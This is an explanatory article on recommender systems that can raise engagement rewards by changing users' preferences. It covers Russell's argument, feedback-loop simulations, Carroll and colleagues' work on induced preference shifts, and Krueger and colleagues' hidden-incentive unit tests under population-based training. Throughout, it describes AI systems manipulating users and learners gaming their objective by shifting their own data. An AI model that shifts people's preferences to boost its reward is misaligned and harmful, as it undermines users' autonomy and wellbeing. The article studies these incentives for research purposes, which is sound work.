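# Recommender systems that gain by changing their users' preferences, and the definition of AI manipulation by incentives

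## How a recommender can gain by changing what its users want

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user of a service, such as the next video on YouTube, the posts at the top of a social media feed, or the products on an online shop's front page. Companies usually build these systems to increase some measure of user response, like clicks or viewing time. A system can raise that measure by serving its users' preferences better, or by changing those preferences so that they become easier to serve.

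Software scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of the second method. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes both methods and considers changing users a form of cheating in news recommendation and many other cases, because the algorithm has altered the task instead of solving it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to describe this possibility precisely, using simulations, causal diagrams, and definitions of manipulation that do not depend on anyone's motives.

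### Engagement as a reward

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that most large recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then reduces the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to the few hundred or few thousand that might suit the user at that moment. A slower model scores each of these, and a final step reorders the best of them, for instance so that a single source does not fill the screen.

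The score is largely a forecast of what the user will do. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified scoring formula from the researchers Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, in which P stands for probability and dwell time for how long the user lingers on the item:

value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

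With these weights, one extra percentage point on the chance of a share counts as much as ten on the chance of a like. The negative terms mean that platforms do not rank by user response alone, but the ranking still depends mainly on predicted response. X, formerly Twitter, released code for its feed in January 2026, and according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the system ranks everything by predicted probabilities of engagement.

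Stray and colleagues define engagement as user behaviour that occurs in the ordinary use of a platform and that people take as a sign of value to the user, the platform or someone else. When a system is trained to increase engagement, engagement is its reward, meaning the number that training pushes up.

Engagement is a practical reward because clicks arrive by the million at no extra cost, whereas platforms rarely collect data on how much users benefit, according to *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024). Engagement also goes with things companies care about, such as whether users stay, and *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, uses that correlation as part of its justification for measuring it. But people engage for many reasons. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that they may reply because a post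 made them angry, click to find out what a headline meant, or watch addictive videos out of temptation.

### Click predictors, bandits and reinforcement learners

Whether a recommender can gain by changing its users depends on how engineers set up its training. The simplest case is a click predictor, which uses past records to estimate the chance that a given user will click on a given item. A separate rule then shows the user the items with the highest chances. Training makes these estimates more accurate and takes the users as they are.

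A bandit recommender gets feedback only on items it has shown, so it must sometimes show an item to learn about it, instead of the item that currently looks best. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing a row of them can find out which pays best only by playing. Afsar, Crump and Far (2021) explain in *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* that actions in a bandit problem cannot affect the state of the environment. This restriction matters here because real users may well change in response to what they see, and a bandit model cannot represent that change.

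Reinforcement learning lifts the restriction. At each step the system observes a state (whatever it has on record about the user and the session so far), takes an action (shows some items), receives a reward and arrives at a new state, which can depend on what it showed. The rule that picks an action from what the system has observed is its policy. The aim, in the standard formulation that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Over H steps, with s for states, a for actions and R for the reward, that sum is

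R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}).

H is the horizon. Researchers call a system myopic if its horizon is one, meaning that it counts only the immediate reward. Many systems replace the sharp cut-off with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ so that distant clicks count for less. *RecoMind* (2025), for example, treats browsing as a sequence of states and actions and trains a policy for engagement over the whole session.

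A recommender can be formally a bandit and still have a reward that depends on what users do weeks later. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a podcast recommender of this kind at Spotify, whose target is a listener's average engagement over the 60 days after a recommendation. If a show makes its listeners keener to listen during that time, the extra listening counts in the show's favour.

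### What "preference" means in these models

A platform records clicks but has to infer users' tastes, so the models treat those tastes as a hidden variable that influences clicks. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represent each user's tastes at time t as a list of numbers uₜ, and each item as a list x of the same length. The item's value to the user is uₜ·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. A choice model then converts values into probabilities. In their simulation, the chance that a user picks an item is proportional to e^(β uₜ·x), adjusted for how common that item is among those on offer.

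β sets how closely choices follow values. If two items are equally common, and one is worth 1 to the user and the other 0, the user picks the better one about 73% of the time when β = 1 and about 98% of the time when β = 4. Researchers never observe uₜ, so they infer it from choices, assuming their choice model is roughly right. A preference shift is a change in uₜ over time, and it is an induced shift if the recommender's choices caused it.

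This is a thin notion of preference, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge when they call it "a latent for instantaneous behavior". It describes what the user would pick now rather than what they want for their life as a whole. It still differs from behaviour, because a user with fixed preferences will click differently when the options change, and sometimes by chance.

A preference is also different from a belief. Someone may click on alarming posts because they believe the posts report real dangers. Correcting that belief would stop the clicking without changing what the person cares about. Some models do not separate the two. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a single variable for a person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what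 the system does.

Preference in this sense differs most from considered judgement. Brown borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires people have and the desires they endorse on reflection, and applies it to a user who scrolls past one video and stops for twelve seconds on another. The platform logs the same twelve seconds whether the user likes such videos and wants more of them, found this one eye-catching but thinks watching it was a waste of time, was hate-watching it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse had started talking.

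Brown cites experimental evidence of this gap. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Their clicks had evidently been a poor guide to how they wanted to spend their time. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly from fast emotional reactions, because these are more frequent and easier to predict than reflective choices. Even reflective preferences may not be the final standard. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those things but not a substitute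 for them.

### An example: news and outrage

In a simplified, invented example, a feed shows one post at a time, either a news report or an outrage post, and its reward is the number of clicks. The probability that the user clicks on a news report stays at 0.5. The probability that the user clicks on an outrage post starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 each time the feed shows one, up to 0.8.

| Number of posts | Expected clicks if all are news | Expected clicks if all are outrage |
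|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The outrage column gives expected clicks of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for the first four posts, then 0.8 for every later post. A myopic learner compares 0.5 for news with 0.4 for outrage and shows news. Over three posts, showing only news and showing only outrage yield the same total. Over four or more, a learner that finds the best policy will show outrage from the first post, and no mixture of the two does better. It loses a tenth of a click on the first post but recovers this by the third, because the earlier outrage posts have made the user more likely to click on outrage.

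Outrage can be the better plan even for a system that does not look far ahead. If the feed runs forever and the system discounts future clicks, this happens once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.52, so that the next click counts for just over half as much as the current one.

The result depends on scoring each click by the user's preferences at that moment. If all ten outrage posts were scored by the user's original click probability of 0.4, they would earn 4.0, which is less than news. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the same point with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until a system exposes him to them. The first exposure scores −100 under his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 under his new preferences. The system therefore gains by converting him whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

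Short horizons can also cause problems. In the same paper's clickbait example, an overselling headline earns a click today but reduces the user's trust in the platform later, so a myopic system shows it, while a system with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The arithmetic also doesn't establish whether the change is bad. If jazz replaced outrage and pop replaced news, the same numbers would describe a listener acquiring a taste for jazz. Carroll and colleagues also found that changing the story about Bob, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make the influence look welcome.

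### Four separate claims

People who worry that recommenders change their users may be asserting any of four things:

1. Users' preferences shift.
2. The recommender's choices cause the shift.
3. The shift raises the recommender's reward.
4. The system learned to cause the shift because doing so raises its reward.

Clicks can rise even when a user's preferences stay the same. Suppose that clicks on outrage posts rise from 40% to 80% over a month. The posts may have got better, or the news duller. Or the software may have started with a poor estimate of a user who had liked outrage all along, and then found posts that suited them better. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), once a system keeps learning from its users' responses, it becomes difficult to tell whether it has learned about them, whether they have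 changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

If users' preferences changed, the cause might have been something other than the recommender, such as an election campaign. Attributing the change to the recommender requires knowing what would have happened without it, which is why the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues defines influence by comparison with a system that does nothing.

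A recommender may cause a shift in a user's preferences and still gain nothing from it. If the ceiling in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.8, outrage posts would still change the user, but a feed that showed only outrage would stay a tenth of a click behind one that showed only news, however long it ran.

The hardest claim to establish is that the system learned to cause the shift because doing so increased its reward. A myopic feed can cause the same shift even though nothing in its training favoured changing the user. Like a bandit algorithm, it usually shows the post more likely to be clicked but occasionally picks another at random. If it happens to show two outrage posts, the user's chance of clicking outrage rises to 0.6, above the 0.5 for news. The feed then switches to outrage, and the chance climbs to 0.8, as it does with the ten-step learner. But the ten-step learner regularly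 chooses outrage early on, when the chance of a click is 0.4 for outrage and 0.5 for news. This lowers its expected clicks at first, and only the later shift makes up for them.

The case attracted people who wanted to define manipulation without human-like intention, because a feed could lead a user from news to outrage even though no designer planned it and nothing in the software resembles a wish to deceive. But engineers write down the feed's reward, so one can ask whether changing the user would increase it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists incentives as a separate component of manipulation, alongside intent, covertness and harm.

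## Early arguments and feedback-loop simulations, 2017 to 2020

Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (*Unknowable Manipulators*, 2017) were among the first to argue that a social network's feed could learn to manipulate its users with existing methods. They model the feed as a reinforcement learner. Its state includes what is on the screen and a rough estimate of the user's state of mind, its actions are the posts it can show, and its reward is the network's profit or a proxy such as time spent on the site. They see a risk of manipulation because the network holds detailed records on its users, gets quick feedback on how they respond, and can use learning methods that find strategies its own engineers don't understand. The feed could manipulate users without the company intending it to.

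They define manipulation as "the art of deliberately influencing a person's behaviour to benefit some objective" and sort it into three orders, which they illustrate with a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. Asking customers to buy another drink is first-order manipulation, which is direct and has an obvious aim. Advertisements showing happy drinkers are second-order, since they work indirectly but customers can still see their purpose. Free salty snacks are third-order, because most customers get thirsty without realising that the owner intended it. Similarly, a feed that sells energy drinks might start by advertising to tired students before exams, and later show them posts that disrupt their sleep before advertising to them, because this increases sales.

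The paper contains no experiment and argues from analogy. A program trained to play an Atari boxing game had learned to win by trapping its opponent in a corner, and the paper suggests that a feed might find similar weaknesses in people. During the 2016 US election, companies discovered by trial and error that fake political stories drew the most clicks, and produced as many as they could. This shows that a search for clicks can lead to harmful content, but not that the content changed what readers wanted. The word "deliberately" in the definition also fits badly with a strategy nobody intended.

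### Russell's predictability argument

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, made the best-known version of the claim, in a passage of about a page. It runs as follows:

1. Social media companies typically design their content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown.
2. Showing people what they already like raises that probability, but changing their preferences so that they become more predictable is the real solution, because the algorithm can then find items they are likely to click on.
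3. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.
4. The algorithm learns to modify the user's mind, which is part of its environment, in order to increase its reward.

Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

The second step can work even if the user's total interest stays the same. Suppose a feed shows one political video a day, and a user wants a left-wing video on half of all days and a right-wing one on the rest, with no pattern that the feed can detect. Whatever it shows, she clicks half the time. If she comes to want left-wing videos on nine days out of ten, a feed that always shows them gets clicks on 90% of days, although she is no more interested in politics than before. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly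 predictable. Russell later made the more general point, in the essay *If We Succeed* (2022), that a machine might mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

Russell offered no data for any of the steps. He writes in an endnote that a simple supervised learner, like the click predictor described earlier, may not have the effect unless the company also runs A/B tests, which compare versions of the software on live users. He says bandit algorithms and reinforcement learners will have it if they keep some representation of the user's state or history. This is doubtful for bandits that optimize only for the next click. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues built an environment to test what such short-sighted learners do.

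Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would therefore be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from serving people's present tastes. He also distinguished changing what people want from telling them about things they would have wanted anyway. For example, someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may start watching it reliably without any change in their underlying preferences.

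### Consumption that drifts while tastes stay fixed

Other researchers were meanwhile simulating what happens when a recommender retrains on behaviour that its own recommendations have influenced. In Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, users' preferences can't shift at all. Each item has a fixed value to each user, who can see most of that value (98% on average) before choosing. At every step the user picks the item with the highest score

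n^(−0.8) × (the value the user can see),

where n is the item's place in the recommended ranking. An item in tenth place therefore has to look about 6.3 times as valuable as the item in first place before the user will choose it.

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users and ran the simulation ten times with different random seeds. They tested four common kinds of recommender, which relied on popularity, item attributes, social connections or patterns in past choices. They compared these with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that knew every item's true value. In one version, they trained each system once, after 50 steps, and observed the next 50. In the other, they began training after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90.

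They measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When a system was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every system except the random one made users' choices more alike than they would be under ideal recommendations, and the extra similarity brought no added value. Users who got less value from a system generally also made choices more like those of their nearest neighbour.

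In this model, the recommender influences users only through the ranking term. If users ignored an item's position, they would choose the same items under any recommender. Chaney and colleagues found that their results held for other ranking terms, and people do click more on items near the top of a list, so it is reasonable to assume that position affects choice. Comparing training once with training repeatedly is more informative, because the choice rule is the same in both versions.

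In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 MovieLens users. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds each. One recommended the most popular films a user had not yet seen, one relied on users with similar ratings, and one, called BPR, learned a ranking from past choices. In each round, the recommender trained on the current data and produced a list for every user. Each simulated user then chose a film from their list, with a probability that fell exponentially with the film's rank, and the simulation added the film to that user's profile with an estimated rating.

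Under all three recommenders, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round, most steeply under BPR. Users' profiles also moved steadily away from their original mix of genres. Women made up 28% of the users and supplied a quarter of the ratings. Their profiles moved further than men's and came to resemble the original average for the whole population, which men's ratings dominated.

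Much of this follows from the selection rule, in which a film's rank affects whether the user picks it but the user's taste does not. Someone who dislikes a popular film is no more likely to refuse it than someone who loves it. If a profile holds 50 dramas and 50 comedies, and the user accepts 20 recommended dramas, dramas rise from 50% to 58% of the profile whatever the user thinks of them. Mansoury and colleagues accordingly say that their measure tracks the system's representation of users' tastes rather than the tastes themselves. The drift can still do harm, because the next recommendations are based on that distorted record.

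### Interest that grows with each click

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the preferences themselves change. A user's interest in an item is a number μ, which can be positive or negative, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). That gives 50% when μ is 0, about 73% when μ is 1 and 27% when μ is −1. In the simulation, each time the item appears,

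μ rises by δ if the user clicks, and falls by δ if the user does not,

where δ is a fixed number for each item.

The paper calls a user's interest in an item degenerate if it moves without limit from where it began, and proves sufficient conditions for a weak and a strong form of this when the system keeps showing the item forever. Under weak degeneracy, interest eventually passes any limit, though it may come back. Given a technical continuity condition, this happens if there is some threshold at or above which interest always has a chance of rising, and at or below which it always has a chance of falling. Under strong degeneracy, interest tends to plus or minus infinity. This happens if, in addition, single steps have a maximum size, and the average step is greater than some fixed positive ε whenever interest is high enough and less than −ε whenever it is low enough.

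The condition for weak degeneracy excludes very little. A user whose interest always tends back towards zero can still satisfy it, because even extremely long runs of luck occur over an infinite time. The condition for strong degeneracy requires interest to reinforce itself, and whether it does so in the simulation depends on the sign of δ. If δ is 0.01 and μ is 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per showing. At μ = −1, it falls by the same average amount. High interest therefore tends to rise and low interest tends to fall. If δ is −0.01, these effects reverse and interest tends back towards zero.

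Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half the items had a negative value. Under their rule, interest goes to plus or minus infinity only for items with a positive δ, although they write that this happens for every item.

A simpler version in their appendix, without chance, shows the same dependence. Interest after each showing is (1 + k)μ + b, where μ is interest before the showing and k and b are constants. If k is positive, interest moves exponentially away from its balance point, −b/k, unless it starts there. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at that point. Over 100 showings, the distance from the balance point grows to 2.7 times its original size with k = 0.01 and shrinks to 37% with k = −0.01. A user who gradually tires of an item belongs to the second case, so no recommender could make that user's interest grow without limit.

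The main simulation had 100 items, showed five at each step and ran for 5,000 steps, with results averaged over 30 runs. The authors compared five systems:

- Random chose items without regard to interest.
- Oracle knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five highest.
- Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, had to estimate interests from clicks.
- Optimal Oracle knew each item's δ and showed the five largest.

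The user's interests changed fastest under Optimal Oracle, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. Under every system but Random, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. Random recommendations also caused drift, but slowly, partly because each item appeared only once every 20 steps on average.

The update rule doesn't support the paper's claim that Optimal Oracle maximises long-term clicks as well as drift. If an item has a large δ but the user's starting interest in it is negative, the user usually declines it, likes it less each time and eventually stops clicking on it. Starting interests were equally likely to be positive or negative, so this should happen with about half of the items Optimal Oracle chooses. Plain Oracle avoids such items because it shows what the user already likes, so Optimal Oracle doesn't earn the most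 clicks, even though it changes users fastest.

"Without limit" also makes the change in behaviour sound larger than it is. At μ = 5 the user already clicks more than 99% of the time, so further growth in μ hardly changes how often they click.

Jiang and colleagues found that a steady supply of new items slowed or stopped the drift. When the number of available items grew in proportion to time, the drift stopped under Random, UCB and Thompson sampling over 10,000 steps, but not under either Oracle. Adding a little random noise to Oracle's choices sped up the drift, because it helped the system find items whose appeal grew quickly. More noise slowed the drift.

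### Drift without an incentive

Russell argues that the algorithm changes people because they click more once changed. No recommender in these simulations learned to do this. The recommenders in Chaney's and Mansoury's studies predict or copy past choices, and the bandits in Jiang's estimate what the user will click on now. Optimal Oracle selects items based on how fast they change the user, but its designers gave it that rule. Users' interests drift even under the random recommender, which has no reward.

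Training a system to maximize only the next click would remove any incentive to increase later clicks, but it would not help the users in Jiang's simulation, where Oracle already chooses items without regard to later clicks. Limiting repetition or adding new items might reduce the drift, whether or not the training rewards it.

A commenter on Freitas-Groff's post suggested a way to test whether the incentive Russell describes is at work. If extreme political content did not make people more predictable, would training still select a system that shows as much of it? The commenter guessed that it would, because such content also gets clicks in the short term. If so, the incentive to make users more predictable would not explain why the system shows it.

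### Later models with hand-written rules

Few of the simulations that existed by 2021 could be compared with each other. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) surveyed 15 simulations and found that 12 used purpose-built software. They also found that studies of "filter bubbles" each defined and measured the term differently. They released a shared simulation tool and used it to replicate two earlier studies.

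*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to online shopping, using five years of Amazon purchases by 2,191 people. Simulated shoppers sometimes followed the recommender, which retrained periodically, and otherwise chose for themselves. The feedback loop led individual shoppers, mainly medium and heavy buyers, to buy a wider range of items, but it concentrated total demand on fewer items. Shoppers became more alike under some recommenders but not others, a more mixed result than Chaney's.

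The simulated shoppers have little taste of their own. When they choose for themselves, they pick from a shortlist made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they have often bought and 20% unfamiliar ones. An item's appeal then depends on its popularity, a bonus for rarity, random noise, how much the shopper buys and how concentrated their purchases are. How much they buy changes every item's appeal by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one they choose. A model like this can show how purchases become concentrated, but not whether recommendations change what people want.

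Opinion models do represent such a change. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, describe earlier ones in which users are passive and every recommendation influences them. They also cite a result by Lanzetti and colleagues that recommendations can shift individual opinions while leaving the overall distribution of opinion unchanged, so a survey that looked only at the whole population could miss the effect. In their own model, users can protect themselves by clicking less. Without the influence of friends, a user who clicks on a recommendation r moves from opinion x to

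a × (original opinion) + b × x + (1 − a − b) × r,

where a and b are fixed weights and a is at least as large as b. A user who doesn't click moves back towards the original opinion.

If a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, a user whose opinion starts at 0 and who always clicks on items at 1 ends up at about 0.43, however long the feed continues. In the model, users can also cut their chance of clicking by a fixed factor whenever their opinion has moved too far from its starting point. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions are far enough from that point, the chance of clicking falls to zero and the feed no longer influences them directly, though friends who still click can pass on some of its influence.

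The limit on drift comes from the update rule, as did the runaway growth in the 2019 model. Jiang and colleagues' rule doesn't pull users back towards their original interests. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh include such a pull at every step, citing hedonic adaptation, the psychological theory that people return to a baseline after temporary changes. Neither group estimated its rule from real users. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers typically don't know how users' interests change, and that finding out would require a good measure of those interests, which nobody observes directly. Carroll and colleagues later addressed part of this problem by learning models of users from the users' behaviour.

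## Hidden incentives and the tests that reveal them, 2020

The recommenders in the feedback-loop simulations changed their users, or at least their records of them, without having learned that doing so improved their results. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning algorithm does learn this. They built small artificial environments in which a learner can accept a worse result now in exchange for better results later, and trained algorithms in them that consider only the immediate result. Such algorithms should never accept the worse result, and the plain ones almost never did. Many did once the researchers added an existing method for tuning them, although the measure of performance stayed the same.

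### Shifts that a system causes in its own data

Machine learning methods commonly assume that every example comes from the same source and that no example affects the next. In practice the data often change over time, which researchers call distributional shift. For example, the data for a crash predictor trained on summer driving will change when winter brings snowy roads, but the predictor does not cause that change. Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that the algorithm's behaviour causes.

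Sometimes such a shift is the system's purpose. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make drivers brake so that the crashes it predicts don't happen.

A recommender can shift its data in two ways. Let x be the type of user and y the article that the user clicks on. A change in P(x), the mix of people who use the service, is a covariate shift. A change in P(y|x), the chance that a given type of user clicks on each article, is a concept shift, and only this kind involves a change in preferences. For example, a news site that publishes inflammatory stories may lose its moderate readers and keep those with extreme views, which changes P(x) without changing anyone's preferences. If the stories instead give moderate readers a taste for inflammatory news, P(y|x) changes.

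Losing unpredictable users and making them more predictable can improve a recommender's accuracy by the same amount. Suppose a recommender correctly predicts 90% of clicks for half its users and 50% for the other half, or 70% overall. Accuracy rises to 90% if the less predictable half leaves, or if they stay and become as predictable as the rest. In her doctoral thesis, *Generalizing in the Real World with Representation Learning*, Maharaj (2022) suggests that both could be easier than improving the predictions, because human preferences are complex and people have biases that a recommender can exploit.

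### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

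Engineers routinely hide incentives. A prediction program would score higher on its final test if it fitted itself to the test answers, so that incentive exists. Engineers hide it by keeping the test data out of training.

A recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away users who are harder to predict than others. A click predictor that learns only from the error on each click gets no information about who returns tomorrow, so the incentive stays hidden. It may be revealed if another process compares whole recommenders after a period of use and keeps the most accurate. Even then, the recommender may not pursue it, because working out which articles will drive people away might be too hard, or improving its predictions might raise its score more.

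This makes a recommender's good behaviour difficult to interpret. If it does not change its users' preferences, the incentive may be hidden, or the system may have been too weak to act on it. Krueger and colleagues therefore wrote "unit tests", a software engineering term for small checks of a single property. The test environments are so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

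Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour, which can still happen by accident. It also does not reward a system for keeping people's preferences as they are. The paper describes this as an advantage in most cases, because people also change their preferences for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues wrote in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, that a certain kind of training could create a hidden incentive to shift the data. The 2020 version instead describes the incentive as present from the start and the training as revealing it.

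### Population-based training

The training method in question comes from Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. They designed it at DeepMind to deal with hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model learns. One example is the learning rate, which determines how far each example moves the model. Engineers usually try out settings in separate training runs, either side by side or one after another. Population-based training adjusts them during a single run:

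1. Many learners train in parallel, each with its own settings.
2. After an interval of T steps, the method measures each learner's performance and overwrites the weakest learners with copies of the strongest. Krueger and colleagues replaced the bottom 20% with copies from the top 20%.
3. The method makes small random changes to the settings, and training resumes.

This gives training two loops. In the inner loop, each learner improves by its ordinary method. The outer loop compares the learners and selects which ones continue. Researchers call this meta-learning because the outer loop learns something about how the inner loop should learn.

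The two loops can improve different quantities. For example, Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models in the usual way, while the outer loop selected for BLEU, a standard score of translation quality. The outer loop also copies everything a learner has learned, along with its settings, so it can spread a behaviour directly, whereas a method that only chose settings could do so only indirectly. The outer loop acts many times during a run.

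### A forecast that makes the next one easier

The first unit test is a prediction task without inputs. At each step the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, which the program then draws at random from bell curves centred on zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. If the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5, y₁ is exactly 0; otherwise it has variance σ².

Training penalises squared error. The best prediction on any single step is zero for both numbers. Predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the expected error on that step but removes σ² from the next step's. If σ² is 1, always predicting zero gives an expected error of 2 per step, summed over the two numbers, while always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ gives about 1.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes these larger predictions.

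Plain learners passed because they used gradient descent, which adjusts the predictions after each step to reduce that step's error. By then, the learner can no longer affect the variance of y₁ on that step. The only effect of a high prediction for y₂ that the adjustment includes is the extra 0.25, so training moves the prediction back towards zero.

Learners often failed the test when the researchers added population-based training with a large population. The outer loop scored each learner by its error on the last step of the interval. The random values of y₂ push predictions up and down, so some learners' predictions stray above 0.5 by chance. If a learner's prediction is above 0.5 on the second-last step, y₁ is exactly 0 on the last step. That learner then tends to have a lower error than the others on the last step, so the outer loop tends to copy it.

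### A prisoner's dilemma against the previous move

The second test uses reinforcement learning and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
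|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the reward on the current step by 1/2 and raises the reward on the next step by 1. Steady defection earns −1/2 per step, steady cooperation earns 0, and alternating between them earns −1/4 on average. A learner that counts future rewards does better by cooperating if its discount factor exceeds 1/2.

Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so a learner that behaves as intended will defect, and cooperation counts as failure. Cooperating here corresponds to showing a user an outrage post that gets fewer clicks today in order to make later outrage posts more appealing.

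The learner can't observe its previous action, and its policy is a single adjustable number that sets the probability of defecting. The inner loop used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely when they bring higher rewards. Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating whatever happened before, so REINFORCE should steadily learn to defect, and it did when run on its own.

Under population-based training, the learners often cooperated. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that the effect needed a large enough population and a short enough interval. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to act, and large populations are more likely to contain an exceptional cooperator for it to copy. The researchers drew each learner's initial policy at random from a bell curve, which implies that the most cooperative learner typically starts out cooperating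 about 82% of the time in a population of 10 and about 96% of the time in a population of 1,000.

### Two explanations

One reason for the failures is that the outer loop covers a longer period than the inner one. A learner that cooperates throughout a ten-step interval gives up some reward at every step, but it reaches the last step in a better position than a learner that has been defecting. When the outer loop compares the two at that step, the earlier cooperation gives the cooperator an advantage.

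To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learner to maximise the sum of its last T rewards. This produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1, as the explanation predicts.

Other procedures might extend the period in the same way, including the A/B tests that Russell mentioned, which also compare recommenders after users have responded to them. Ordinary retraining is a less clear case. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how users' responses even to a temporary boost for certain videos can enter a platform's next update. But learning from responses is different from copying whichever model ended up with the most predictable users.

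The longer period can't be the whole story, because population-based training also produced cooperation when T was 1 and the outer loop saw a single reward from each learner. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation. A learner's policy usually changes little from one step to the next, so a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, and the earlier cooperation raises its present reward. If it cooperates with probability p at every step, its average reward is

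(p − 1)/2,

which is −1/2 for a steady defector, −1/4 for one that chooses by coin toss and 0 for a steady cooperator. No learner gains by cooperating on the step that the outer loop measures. Cooperative learners nevertheless have higher average rewards on that step.

The paper illustrates this with five learners, no inner loop, and selection after every step. All five cooperate and earn 0 until the first learner switches to defection and earns 1/2. The outer loop then copies its policy to the second learner, so both defect on the next step. The second earns 1/2 because it cooperated on the previous step, while the first earns −1/2 because it defected.

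The paper stops there and says that the cycle repeats, but the rewards in the table imply otherwise. On the next step, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, because defecting earns more than steady cooperation only once, just after the switch. The outer loop then starts to overwrite defectors with cooperators, and a few steps later no defectors remain.

Selection after every step can't start cooperation in the same way. If all five learners defect and one starts cooperating, it earns −1 on its first step, the lowest reward of the five, and the outer loop immediately overwrites it. In this simplified version, one-step selection preserves cooperation that already exists. The actual experiments began with some cooperation, since about half of the random starting policies cooperated more often than they defected.

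### A bandit that keeps cooperating

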